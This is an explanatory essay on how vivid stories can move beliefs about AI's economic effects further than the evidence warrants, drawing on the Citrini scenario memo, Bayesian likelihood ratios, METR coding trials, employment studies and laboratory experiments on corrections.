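# How narrative displaces evidence in high-uncertainty technology debates

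## What it means for a story to displace evidence

Debates about a new technology usually start years before anyone can observe its main effects. People still have to decide whether to invest in it, regulate it or train for a different job, so they rely on accounts of what it will do. Some work in economics and psychology supports the claim that, when evidence is scarce, a vivid or widely repeated account moves the beliefs of experts, forecasters and investors further than the facts in it justify. Hopeful, frightening and dismissive accounts can all have this effect.

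Artificial intelligence is the main current case. In *Nobody Knows Anything*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) described the uncertainty about AI's economic effects as "a vacuum into which storytelling is flooding". *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, a policy brief from the University of Michigan's Ford School, makes a similar point about emerging technologies in general and finds both positive and negative exaggeration. Testing the claim requires separating several things that people usually call a "story" or "narrative".

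### One account in five forms

In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a memo in the voice of an analyst looking back from June 2028. In its scenario, AI has pushed US unemployment to 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak.

A **story** is an account of particular events, real or invented. The memo contains one about a senior product manager at the software company Salesforce. She earned $180,000, lost her job in a round of layoffs, searched for six months and then drove for Uber for $45,000.

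A **narrative** is a causal account that many people share and use to interpret data. In Citrini Research's "displacement spiral", for example, AI improves, companies cut white-collar staff, those workers spend less, and companies with shrinking margins buy more AI, which restarts the loop. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) likewise treats narratives as what organises people's reading of data, and stories as data from which people form beliefs. *The Macroeconomics of Narratives* (Flynn and Sastry, 2024) represents a narrative as a possibly incorrect model of the world that people combine with outside information.

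Two people can accept every fact and still disagree. In November 2026, US employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and unemployment fell to 4.0%. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", reasoning that an economy near full employment has few people left to hire. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) describes other reactions to the same release, some of them alarmed.

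A **scenario** is a detailed story of one possible future, offered without a probability. The whole memo is one, and its preface describes it as "a scenario, not a prediction". No later event can strictly prove such a document wrong, because its publisher never said how likely the scenario was.

A **forecast** attaches a probability or a number to an outcome that someone can later check. On Metaculus, a site that pools many people's forecasts, the median in December 2026 was for 6.65% fewer US software developers in 2030 than in 2025. Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, turned the memo into a forecast. Its conditions included unemployment above 10% in the official monthly figures, a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500 and negative annual consumer price inflation. In early 2026 traders put the odds at about 30%. Kalshi's version leaves out the product manager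 and the spiral and keeps only the numerical conditions. A banking crisis with no connection to AI could meet several of them, so a "yes" would not show that the memo's narrative was right.

**Evidence** is an observation that is more probable if one account is true than if its rival is. The memo includes an invented news headline for October 2026, in which US job openings drop below 5.5 million, that can be checked against the real figure. Openings that month were 7.7 million, the highest since May 2024, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). The memo also has white-collar openings collapsing, but Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reported that they drove much of the increase, with 162,000 more openings in finance and insurance and 108,000 more in professional and business services.

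These figures are strong evidence against the scenario but weaker evidence against the narrative, since a spiral could begin later than the memo's dates. November's 4.0% unemployment rate is almost no evidence for or against either, because headline unemployment also stays low in late 2026 in the memo.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures that difference. It is the probability of an observation if one account is true, divided by its probability if the rival account is true. Evidence is weak when the ratio is close to 1.

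Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, uses the ratio directly. First turn a probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). Then:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader gives even chances to two accounts, one in which AI sharply cuts white-collar employment within a few years and one in which it does not. She then learns of a hiring figure that had a 60% chance of appearing if the first account is true and a 50% chance if the second is. This multiplies her odds on the first account by 60/50, from 1 to 1.2, which raises its probability from 50% to 1.2/2.2, or 54.5%.

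Now suppose she meets the same figure inside a gripping account of one ruined career, which adds no other information, and comes away 75% sure. A probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, so she has reacted as if the ratio were 3. **Displacement** is the part of a change in belief that a story causes beyond what its evidence warrants. Here it is 20.5 percentage points. She would have needed about six independent observations of the original strength to justify 75%, because 1.2⁶ is roughly 3.

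The size in percentage points depends on where a person starts, as the table of justified beliefs shows.

| Likelihood ratio | Belief after a 10% prior | Belief after a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 11.8% | 54.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 10 | 52.6% | 90.9% |

A reader who began at 10% and made the same mistake would arrive at 25% instead of 11.8%, a gap of only 13 points. In both cases she has overstated the ratio by a factor of 2.5, so the factor is a better measure than the gap for comparing people.

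By this definition, a story can displace evidence without containing anything false. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) gave people true details with a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and many still revised their beliefs, as if the two possibilities were equally likely. A ratio of 1 is convenient for experimenters because people should not revise their beliefs at all, whatever they believed before. Outside the laboratory, people have to estimate the ratio. Anyone who thinks the Citrini memo moved investors too far therefore needs to estimate how far it should have moved them, and reasonable people will differ over that estimate.

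The same arithmetic applies to reassuring stories. In one popular example, cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers rose for the next twenty years. Citrini Research mentions this story as part of the most popular counter-argument to its scenario. A reader whose belief in large AI job losses drops from 50% to 20% on hearing it is drawing a strong conclusion from one machine and one occupation, because a drop that size treats the episode as four times as probable if AI does not cause large job losses as if it does.

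### Legitimate uses of stories

People can learn from a story without it displacing evidence, most simply when the story summarises that evidence. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reported that unemployment among recent US graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. A newspaper profile of one jobless graduate can convey that finding in a form people remember. The profile is fair if its readers end up with about the same belief as people who saw only the figures.

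A story can also propose a hypothesis. Citrini Research said it wanted to model a scenario that had been "relatively underexplored". The arithmetic above doesn't cover this case, because Bayes' rule redistributes belief among possibilities a person already considers and doesn't specify how much to give a newly noticed one. Someone who had never considered that white-collar layoffs might threaten the mortgage market can reasonably give the idea a probability of a few percent after reading the memo, even without new data, but would need observations before calling it probable.

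A story that explains a mechanism is harder to distinguish from one that displaces evidence. On Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, one forecaster argues that job losses may lag well behind the technology, citing workers who processed photographic film. Their numbers fell by half between 2010 and 2015, although their technology was already nearly obsolete in 2010. A reader may change her view considerably after seeing this case, because she had not worked out what followed from things she already knew. The change is sound if the reasoning still persuades her without the names and scenes. Even then, one occupation shows that a slow decline is possible, but not how common it is.

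### Scoring a forecast

To find out whether beliefs were too strong, we have to compare them with the **ground truth**, the outcome that shows which account was right. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the **Brier score**, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

Kalshi's traders gave the Citrini scenario a 30% chance. If the listed conditions are met, that forecast scores (0.30 − 1)², or 0.49. If they are not, it scores (0.30 − 0)², or 0.09. A person who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

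Squaring the gap means a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by reporting what she believes. If she believes 30%, her expected score is 0.21 when she reports 30%, since 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, and 0.25 when she reports 10% to sound more decisive. Musolff and colleagues used a related rule in their experiments, in which a participant's chance of a bonus fell with the squared distance between the stated belief and the truth.

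The score also measures how much displacement worsens a forecast. If 54.5% is the right degree of belief, the reader who holds 75% has an expected Brier score of about 0.29. She would have done better to ignore the hiring figure and stay at 50%, which scores 0.25, even though the figure pointed in the right direction.

Scoring a forecast requires a **resolution**, the moment and rule that determine whether it counts as true or false. The rule can need a lot of detail. Good Judgment Open's *For which month will the US next report the civilian unemployment rate* (2025), which concerns a rate of 4.8% or higher, specifies the official database and counts the first revision of each monthly figure but no later ones. One resolved question reveals little about a forecaster, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. It takes many questions to check **calibration**, the match between stated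 probabilities and how often the events occur.

### The argument and what would refute it

The claim that narrative displaces evidence in technology debates rests on four premises:

1. Current evidence about a new technology is thin.
2. Stories then move belief further than their evidence warrants.
3. These beliefs spread, and enter market prices and expert opinion.
4. Ground truth comes too late to correct them.

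The strong form of the claim needs all four. Without the spread, for example, it is only a finding about individual psychology, with little bearing on investment or policy.

The premise that evidence is thin would be wrong if today's data had likelihood ratios far from 1 on the questions people dispute, and there is some reason to think they might. Fortune (2026) reported that the trading firm Citadel Securities answered the Citrini memo with real-time economic data within days, and the October job openings data did show events departing from the memo's timetable. But it is easier to refute a timetable than to determine how AI will affect employment over a decade. Early signals on that question conflict, because Metaculus notes that Stanford researchers argue AI has already affected early-career work, while the Budget Lab at Yale does not yet see strong signals.

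Experiments can test whether stories move belief too far. That claim would be doubtful if people who received evidence as a story reached, on average, the beliefs Bayes' rule implies, or if the effect vanished among professionals with money at stake. The effect may also depend more on a story's emotional direction than on its form. When Musolff and colleagues replaced glowing or damning stories with neutral ones, the extra effect on belief was no longer statistically detectable.

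Thompson, drawing on press accounts, notes that IBM's shares fell 13% on the Monday after the Citrini memo appeared. The story could have displaced evidence, or investors could have learned something true. Flynn and Sastry faced the same ambiguity with optimistic language in company reports. If the optimism reflected inside news, the optimistic firms should have done better afterwards, but they had lower profitability and stock returns. The same test can be applied to other cases. The premise that narrative displaces evidence in market prices and expert opinion would fail if shifts that follow a popular narrative regularly predicted real outcomes. It would also fail if individual errors cancelled out, leaving market prices and median forecasts roughly where the evidence put them.

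The delay in learning who was right is hard to dispute. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14% chance that a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms all humans at many tasks, would best match the world of 2030. They also made economic forecasts for 2030 and 2050, and nobody can score any of these forecasts yet. But the claim that errors therefore go uncorrected could be wrong. Correction can start long before the outcomes are known if people revise towards the eventual answer as partial results come in, or if accuracy on questions that resolve within months reliably identifies who will be right about 2030.

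## Why current data about a new technology settle so little

How soon people can correct a mistaken belief about a new technology depends on how much they can learn from the first few years of data. For AI's effect on economic growth, a short calculation shows that they can learn very little.

### How many years of growth data it takes

When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed economists, their median forecast for US growth in 2025–2029 was 2.5% a year. Most comparable forecasts from government agencies and private firms are close to 2.0%. Suppose that one of these two rates is the true average, and that growth in a single year typically strays from the average by about 2 percentage points (its standard deviation). The average of *n* years of data then has a standard error, or typical error, of 2/√*n* points. By a common rule of thumb, we can tell two rates apart once the gap between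 them equals two standard errors:

0.5 = 2 × 2/√*n*, so √*n* = 8 and *n* = 64

Telling apart two growth rates that differ by half a percentage point would take about 64 years of data. Telling 3.5% from 2.0% would take only about seven, because the gap is three times as large and the time needed falls with the square of the gap. Economists forecast 3.5% growth for the late 2040s if AI progress by 2030 is rapid. On the same condition, specialists at AI companies and policy organisations forecast 5.3%.

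The table shows these comparisons as likelihood ratios, calculated on the assumption that yearly growth follows a bell curve and that the recorded average matches the higher rate.

| Rates compared | Likelihood ratio after one year | After five years | Years until the gap equals two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% and 2.0% | 1.03 | 1.2 | 64 |
| 3.5% and 2.0% | 1.3 | 4.1 | 7 |
| 5.3% and 2.0% | 3.9 | about 900 | 1.5 |

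Growth data could therefore confirm a prediction of dramatic growth fairly quickly once that growth arrived, but many estimates of AI's contribution are modest. The Institute's paper cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which expects 0.4 to 1.3 points in countries highly exposed to AI. With the same 2-point variation, detecting an effect in the OECD's range would take between 9 and 100 years, and detecting one of the size Acemoglu expects would take more than 3,000 years.

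The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that each year is independent and the true rate is constant. Even a clear rise in growth would not show that AI caused it.

### Lagging effects and imperfect proxies

Evidence is thin partly because a technology's effects lag behind its adoption. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some economists explained their forecasts by arguing that productivity gains came decades after electricity, cars and personal computers were in widespread use. During such a lag, people who expect a transformation and people who expect almost no effect both predict flat statistics, so flat statistics barely favor either view (their likelihood ratio is close to 1). An optimist can also blame the lag indefinitely unless she says in advance when the effect should appear.

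Faster data usually measure a proxy for the quantity people care about. Even estimates of AI use depend on the proxy. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, cite research that puts adoption among US workers at nearly 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 2024 estimate that generative AI assisted 3.35% of work hours, and economists expected only 10.1% by 2030. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that one coding tool, Anthropic's Claude Code, wrote about 4% of the code changes on the hosting site GitHub. These figures are compatible, because a worker who consults a chatbot once a fortnight counts as an adopter. People can therefore quote the 50% figure to support a story about universal adoption, or the 3.35% figure to support one about a passing fad.

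Studies of employment rely on another proxy, the "AI exposure" of an occupation. In one widely used version, raters judge whether access to a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. This measures what AI could do in a job, which may be quite different from how employers use it. Equitable Growth, a US research organisation, notes that the quality of research using these scores depends on how researchers calculate them. Job postings may also be a poor guide to hiring, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that generative AI can lead employers to post more vacancies that they have less intention of filling.

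Software companies often count accepted code changes per engineer. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, points out that this measures the volume of output rather than productivity. It also describes automatically recorded data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. Someone who looked only at the number of accepted changes would conclude that AI had made the teams much more productive.

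### METR's trials of AI coding tools

A randomised experiment avoids many of these problems, and coding seems a good subject for one, since tasks are short and researchers can measure how long they take. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR in which sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task. Since every developer did both kinds of task, differences in skill could not easily explain the result. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

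The developers forecast that AI would cut their completion time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that AI had cut it by 20%. AI actually increased their completion time by 19%.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and it applies to a small group using tools that are now old. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust takeaway than the claim that AI slows developers down. This matters because so many accounts of AI's benefits come from users' own impressions. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the randomised trial that found a slowdown. The trial and the survey covered different groups and used different measures,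 so this doesn't prove that the survey answers are wrong. But METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any subgroup, and METR suspects that they had the earlier gap between perception and measurement in mind.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Taken at face value, these results mean AI probably helped, though both intervals include no effect.

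METR warned against taking its estimates at face value, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One said he avoided issues that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2. Suppose half of a developer's tasks are like that and AI makes no difference to the rest. If he submits only the rest, the trial will show no speedup, even though AI saves him a lot of time. METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound and that the data were only very weak evidence of how much faster developers had become. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put people off, and developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to report how long each task took.

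In the second trial, a good research design quickly stopped working because AI had become useful enough that people would no longer accept a fair comparison. *Vibe Coding* also misreports the trial's result, describing the original group's estimate as "essentially unchanged" when it had gone from 19% slower to 18% faster.

### Rival readings of the jobs data

Researchers cannot randomly assign AI to whole economies, so employment studies compare groups that differ in many other ways. The best-known example, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, uses payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for US employers. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most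 exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15% a year earlier. The paper found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job losses across the economy.

Three details of the decline support the case for blaming AI. It is steepest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. Firms are hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs rather than dismissing more. And a correction after the pandemic explains only some of the fall. The relative position of exposed occupations has dropped by about 30 percentage points since its 2020 peak, but only the first 13 points reversed the pandemic boom.

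The same paper lists reasons for doubt. Young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations did 18 points worse than those in the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points, which is only marginally significant. It is hard to know whether to make this adjustment. If graduates' jobs deteriorated for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling, the smaller figure is better. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect being measured. The data can't easily settle this, because graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

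ADP's clients may also be unrepresentative. From 2022 to 2024 the gap was 13.2 points in ADP's payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The interval around the survey estimate included zero. Part of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights that survey. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, say that no single study, including their own, is definitive.

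By contrast, researchers at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no clear relationship between AI exposure and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). The mix of occupations was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but that trend had started before generative AI spread. Their October 2026 update again found no connection, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, likewise found that unemployment had risen by 0.77 points since 2022 among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed.

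These findings conflict less than the headlines about them do. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a large drop in their employment barely affects the figure for all ages combined. The economy-wide studies can rule out large, general job losses so far, but they are poorly suited to detecting a drop in one small group. The payroll study can detect one, though it cannot show that AI caused it.

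Rising interest rates and remote work also fit the timing. According to a review by Brookings, a US think tank, Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job postings in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and that rising interest rates fit the timing better than AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that interest rates do not explain why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. Their later data support them, since the gap kept widening after rates peaked, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the estimate. Remote work is harder to dismiss. Using social media profiles and job postings, Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work substantially weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find this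 in the payroll data and attribute the disagreement to differences between the datasets.

Studies of which firms use AI seem to test its effects more directly, but they still leave the cause uncertain. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines among early-career workers, but the declines were not strongly linked to whether a firm had adopted generative AI. This is evidence against AI as the direct cause but doesn't rule it out. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and some may stop hiring juniors because of what they expect it to do soon.

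Studies from late 2026 have not ended the disagreement:

- *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that the new graduates most exposed to AI had initial employment 5 points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.
- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, whether they compared it with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed didn't change the result.
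- Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 implies. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.
- Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, linked AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to 34.8 million job postings. Firms one standard deviation more exposed to agents had 2.11% lower growth in postings over the next six months. The decline occurred mainly in non-senior jobs.

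The two graduate studies can both be right. A graduate who takes a worse-paid job outside her field lowers average earnings without appearing in the unemployment figures, and the survey that Fairlie and Wu used is too small to reveal much about narrow groups. The "missing jobs" figure depends entirely on assuming that the old trend would have continued. Tsyvinski's finding is the most direct evidence about recent AI, partly because general AI use, unlike use of agents, did not predict fewer job postings. Its weakness is that it measures a firm's exposure by how closely its share price moves with weekly use of AI agents. Share prices reflect what investors believe, so if investors sold companies because of a popular story that they were vulnerable, and some of these companies were already struggling, the measure would link agents to a decline that had other causes. Tsyvinski checked the measure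 against what firms said about AI in filings and earnings calls, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it, because executives hear the same stories.

This evidence makes it more probable that AI has begun to reduce entry-level hiring in some occupations, because that explanation predicts a gap concentrated among young workers and automated tasks more clearly than its rivals do. But it is weak evidence about whether white-collar employment will fall sharply over the next decade, because we would expect junior hiring to drop both at the start of a collapse and at the start of an ordinary adjustment in which firms reorganise and then hire again.

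### What experts disagree about

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey helps identify which missing evidence matters most. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of the jobs that take such a person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most tasks. Economists gave the rapid scenario the 14% chance mentioned earlier.

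Economists thought the moderate scenario the most likely, giving it a 47.4% chance on average and the slow one 38.6%. Yet all four groups had median growth forecasts for 2030 between 2.4% and 2.5%, close to the recent rate. In the rapid scenario, the economists forecast growth of 3.3% and expected the share of adults working or seeking work to drop from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with an 80% range from 45.5% to 61% for the 2050 share.

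To find out why forecasts differed, the researchers fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers, combined the distributions and divided the total variance, a measure of spread, into four parts. For growth in 2030, the shares were:

| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
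| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

If two economists both gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, but one expected 3% growth in it and the other 5%, their difference would belong in the second row. If they agreed about growth in every scenario but gave the rapid one chances of 5% and 40%, their difference would belong in the fourth. The value in the second row is more than fifty times the value in the fourth, so economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy and very little about how fast it will arrive. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued that the disagreement is "about the AI, not about the economics".

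The method probably overstates the contrast between pace and effects. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, but economists disagreed about how likely the slow one was. A quarter gave it less than 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Some disagreement about pace is therefore counted in the row for economic effects. The researchers also acknowledge that two people may have imagined different abilities under the same label. However, the largest entry is each economist's own uncertainty, which does not depend on this distinction.

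### Where evidence is abundant

Although evidence about AI is generally thin, it is plentiful and often decisive on tasks where people or computers can quickly check the answer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI's score on a software engineering benchmark rose from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. In mathematics, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. This is very strong evidence against the view that AI can only repeat known mathematics.

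Evidence about AI's performance on verifiable tasks arrives fast partly because a computer can check a proof without waiting for firms, workers or customers to react. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. They argue that how quickly AI affects society will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

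Proofs and benchmark scores may be strong evidence about what AI can do but much weaker evidence about growth or employment. Stories about AI often blur that difference. Optimists and alarmists can go from a solved problem to a transformed economy in one sentence, and sceptics can treat flat employment figures as proof that the technology doesn't work. Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked within months, but equally clear data on growth could take decades, and most decisions about AI can't wait that long.

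## How stories and statistics change beliefs

Researchers can rarely tell from data on AI and jobs how far a story should have moved people's beliefs. They can in laboratory experiments, because they set the probabilities themselves.

### Stories about the wrong company

Musolff and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and asked them about four invented companies. Several analysts had evaluated each company, and participants guessed what share of the evaluations were positive. They knew a computer had picked the share at random, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely, so the best initial guess was 50%.

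Participants then saw one analyst's verdict on each company, good or bad. For two of the four companies, the analyst also gave reasons, such as the exceptional quality of the company's leaders, in a paragraph or a short video. Participants knew there was an even chance that the analyst was describing a different company. They made a guess, learned which company the analyst meant, and guessed again. More accurate guesses gave them a better chance of a $30 bonus.

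Bayes' rule determines how far the verdict alone should move the estimate. If one randomly chosen evaluation is positive, another is twice as likely to be positive as negative, so the estimate should rise from 50% to 66.7%. It should rise half as far when there is an even chance that the verdict concerns another company, and not at all when the verdict is known to concern another company. The table gives the average movement in the direction of the verdict, in percentage points.

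| What participants knew about the verdict | Bayes' rule, verdict alone | Verdict only | Verdict and story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance that it concerned another company | 8.3 | 9.3 | 18.1 |
| It concerned this company | 16.7 | 16.7 | 25.5 |
| It concerned another company | 0 | 1.3 | 4.2 |

People who saw only the verdict stayed close to Bayes' rule throughout. Before any correction, a story added almost 9 points. When the verdict concerned the right company, people who read a story reacted as if the verdict's likelihood ratio were about 3 instead of 2. It is hard to say how much of this was a mistake, because participants could reasonably suppose that an analyst who gives detailed praise has found an unusually good company.

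That defence fails in the last row. Once participants knew that the analyst had described another company, neither the verdict nor the reasons were relevant, yet those who had seen a story still moved about 3 points further than those who had not (confidence interval roughly 2 to 4). Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because anyone who twice failed a question about the rules could not take part, and the gap was still 4.4 points when participants had to confirm that they had read the correction. It was 3.1 points even when participants learned, before seeing the story, that the analyst meant another company.

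The extra movement was 0.9 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 2.4, for the neutral stories mentioned earlier, in which the analyst described only details such as the company's industry and office locations. It was 2.4 points for glowing or damning stories in text form, so the experiment can't rule out that neutral details have a similar effect.

People were also more confident in the worse answers. After learning that the information was irrelevant, they rated their confidence at 41.6 out of 100 if they had seen a story and 37.6 if they had not. Confidence also rose with the size of the error, more steeply after stories, although Musolff and colleagues had not planned that analysis. If these results apply to investors, those most misled by a story may also be the most willing to bet on it.

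### Why a correction leaves something behind

Musolff and colleagues explain the remaining effect with a model in which a story changes the belief a person starts from. Suppose a participant begins at 50%. Praise for a company's leaders reminds her of well-run companies she knows, which moves her starting point to 54% before she considers the verdict. The verdict then adds 8 points, taking her to 62%. When she learns that the analyst meant another company, she subtracts the 8 points and stops at 54%, because she no longer remembers or recognises that she started at 50%. A verdict without reasons brings fewer companies to mind, and a neutral description brings good and bad ones to mind about equally.

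Several results fit this account. In one experiment, 1,000 people heard praise or criticism of the company, learned that it was irrelevant, and then described the company aloud. Software rated the emotional tone of their voices. The difference in tone between people who had heard praise and people who had heard criticism was about twice as large after stories as after bare verdicts. People also reported more vivid mental images after stories. The most telling result comes from a version in which participants knew from the start that the story was irrelevant. Their beliefs still moved, though they had no reason to react to the verdict, so a failure to undo that reaction can't explain the change.

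The answers to a question about self-awareness are harder to interpret. Across two experiments with 2,000 people, 28% said they had used the irrelevant story. Their beliefs moved by 10.8 points on average, compared with 1 point for everyone else, so they account for about four-fifths of the total effect. Musolff and colleagues take them to be people who noticed the story's influence but could not remove it. Some may instead have decided to use information they were told to ignore, in which case the average effect would partly reflect a misunderstanding of the task.

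Corrections can also fail when nobody has told a story. In *Retractions*, Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis used a box containing two yellow balls, two blue balls and a "truth ball" that was equally likely to be either colour. Participants saw the colours of balls drawn with replacement and estimated the probability that the truth ball was yellow. A yellow draw has a probability of 3/5 if the truth ball is yellow and 2/5 if it is blue, so it should raise the odds on yellow by a factor of 1.5. Sometimes participants then learned that an earlier blue draw had not been the truth ball and was therefore uninformative. Cancelling that draw should raise the odds on yellow by the same factor as a new yellow draw.

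Participants' beliefs moved only about half as far after a retraction as after an equivalent new draw. They stayed 3.2 points away from where they would have been if participants had never seen the retracted ball. Gonçalves and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of retractions. A new draw is direct evidence about the truth ball, but to use a retraction, a person has to work out what the earlier draw implied and reverse it. Participants took longer over retractions and made larger errors. They did better when the retracted draw was the most recent one, since they could return to their previous answer.

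Complexity probably explains little of the result with invented companies, because participants only had to return to 50%, and those who had seen a verdict without a story nearly did. Outside the laboratory, a correction usually cancels one item among many, so people may face both difficulties at once.

It can be reasonable to keep a belief after a correction. Gonçalves and colleagues chose at random which draw to check. If only uninformative draws could have been retracted, each retraction would have made the remaining draws more credible. Similarly, if a newspaper investigates all its reports of AI-related layoffs and withdraws one, readers may have good reason to trust the others more.

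Musolff and colleagues suggest that another story could counter a false story more effectively than statistics could. Ecker et al. (2020) tested a similar idea by comparing narrative corrections with plain ones and measuring the effect after different delays. The narrative corrections were no more effective.

### True details that erase evidence

To study how true but irrelevant details affect beliefs, Albertazzi and colleagues asked 379 participants at the University of Siena which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. In each of ten rounds, participants received a clue and stated a probability of guilt. Each clue had a 45% chance of naming the real thief, a 30% chance of naming the other suspect and a 25% chance of naming neither. Participants knew these figures, so they could work out that a clue naming neither suspect had a likelihood ratio of 1.

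One group received these empty clues as details of the investigation. A second group heard the same theft story, but when the first group got an empty clue, they saw a message that there was no new information. A third group had the same problem with coloured balls instead of suspects, and a white ball gave no information.

| Version | Share of empty clues after which people changed their answer | Average change | Participants whose answers best fit a reset to 50% |
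|---|---|---|---|
| Theft story with irrelevant details | 76.3% | 14.2 points | 36.7% |
| Coloured balls | 63.6% | 10.3 points | 21.6% |
| Theft story with "no information" messages | 61.7% | 5.1 points | 8.9% |

Many participants went back to exactly 50% after an irrelevant detail, even when earlier clues strongly favoured one suspect. Each clue that names a suspect multiplies the odds of his guilt by 1.5, so someone who has seen three clues against the same man should put the probability that he is guilty at 77%. An irrelevant detail should not change her estimate. If she resets to 50% and then sees a fourth clue against him, she reaches only 60%, although the four clues together justify 84%. Most participants who reset seem to have kept reasoning from 50%, because their next answers were much closer to what Bayes' rule implies from 50% than from their earlier beliefs.

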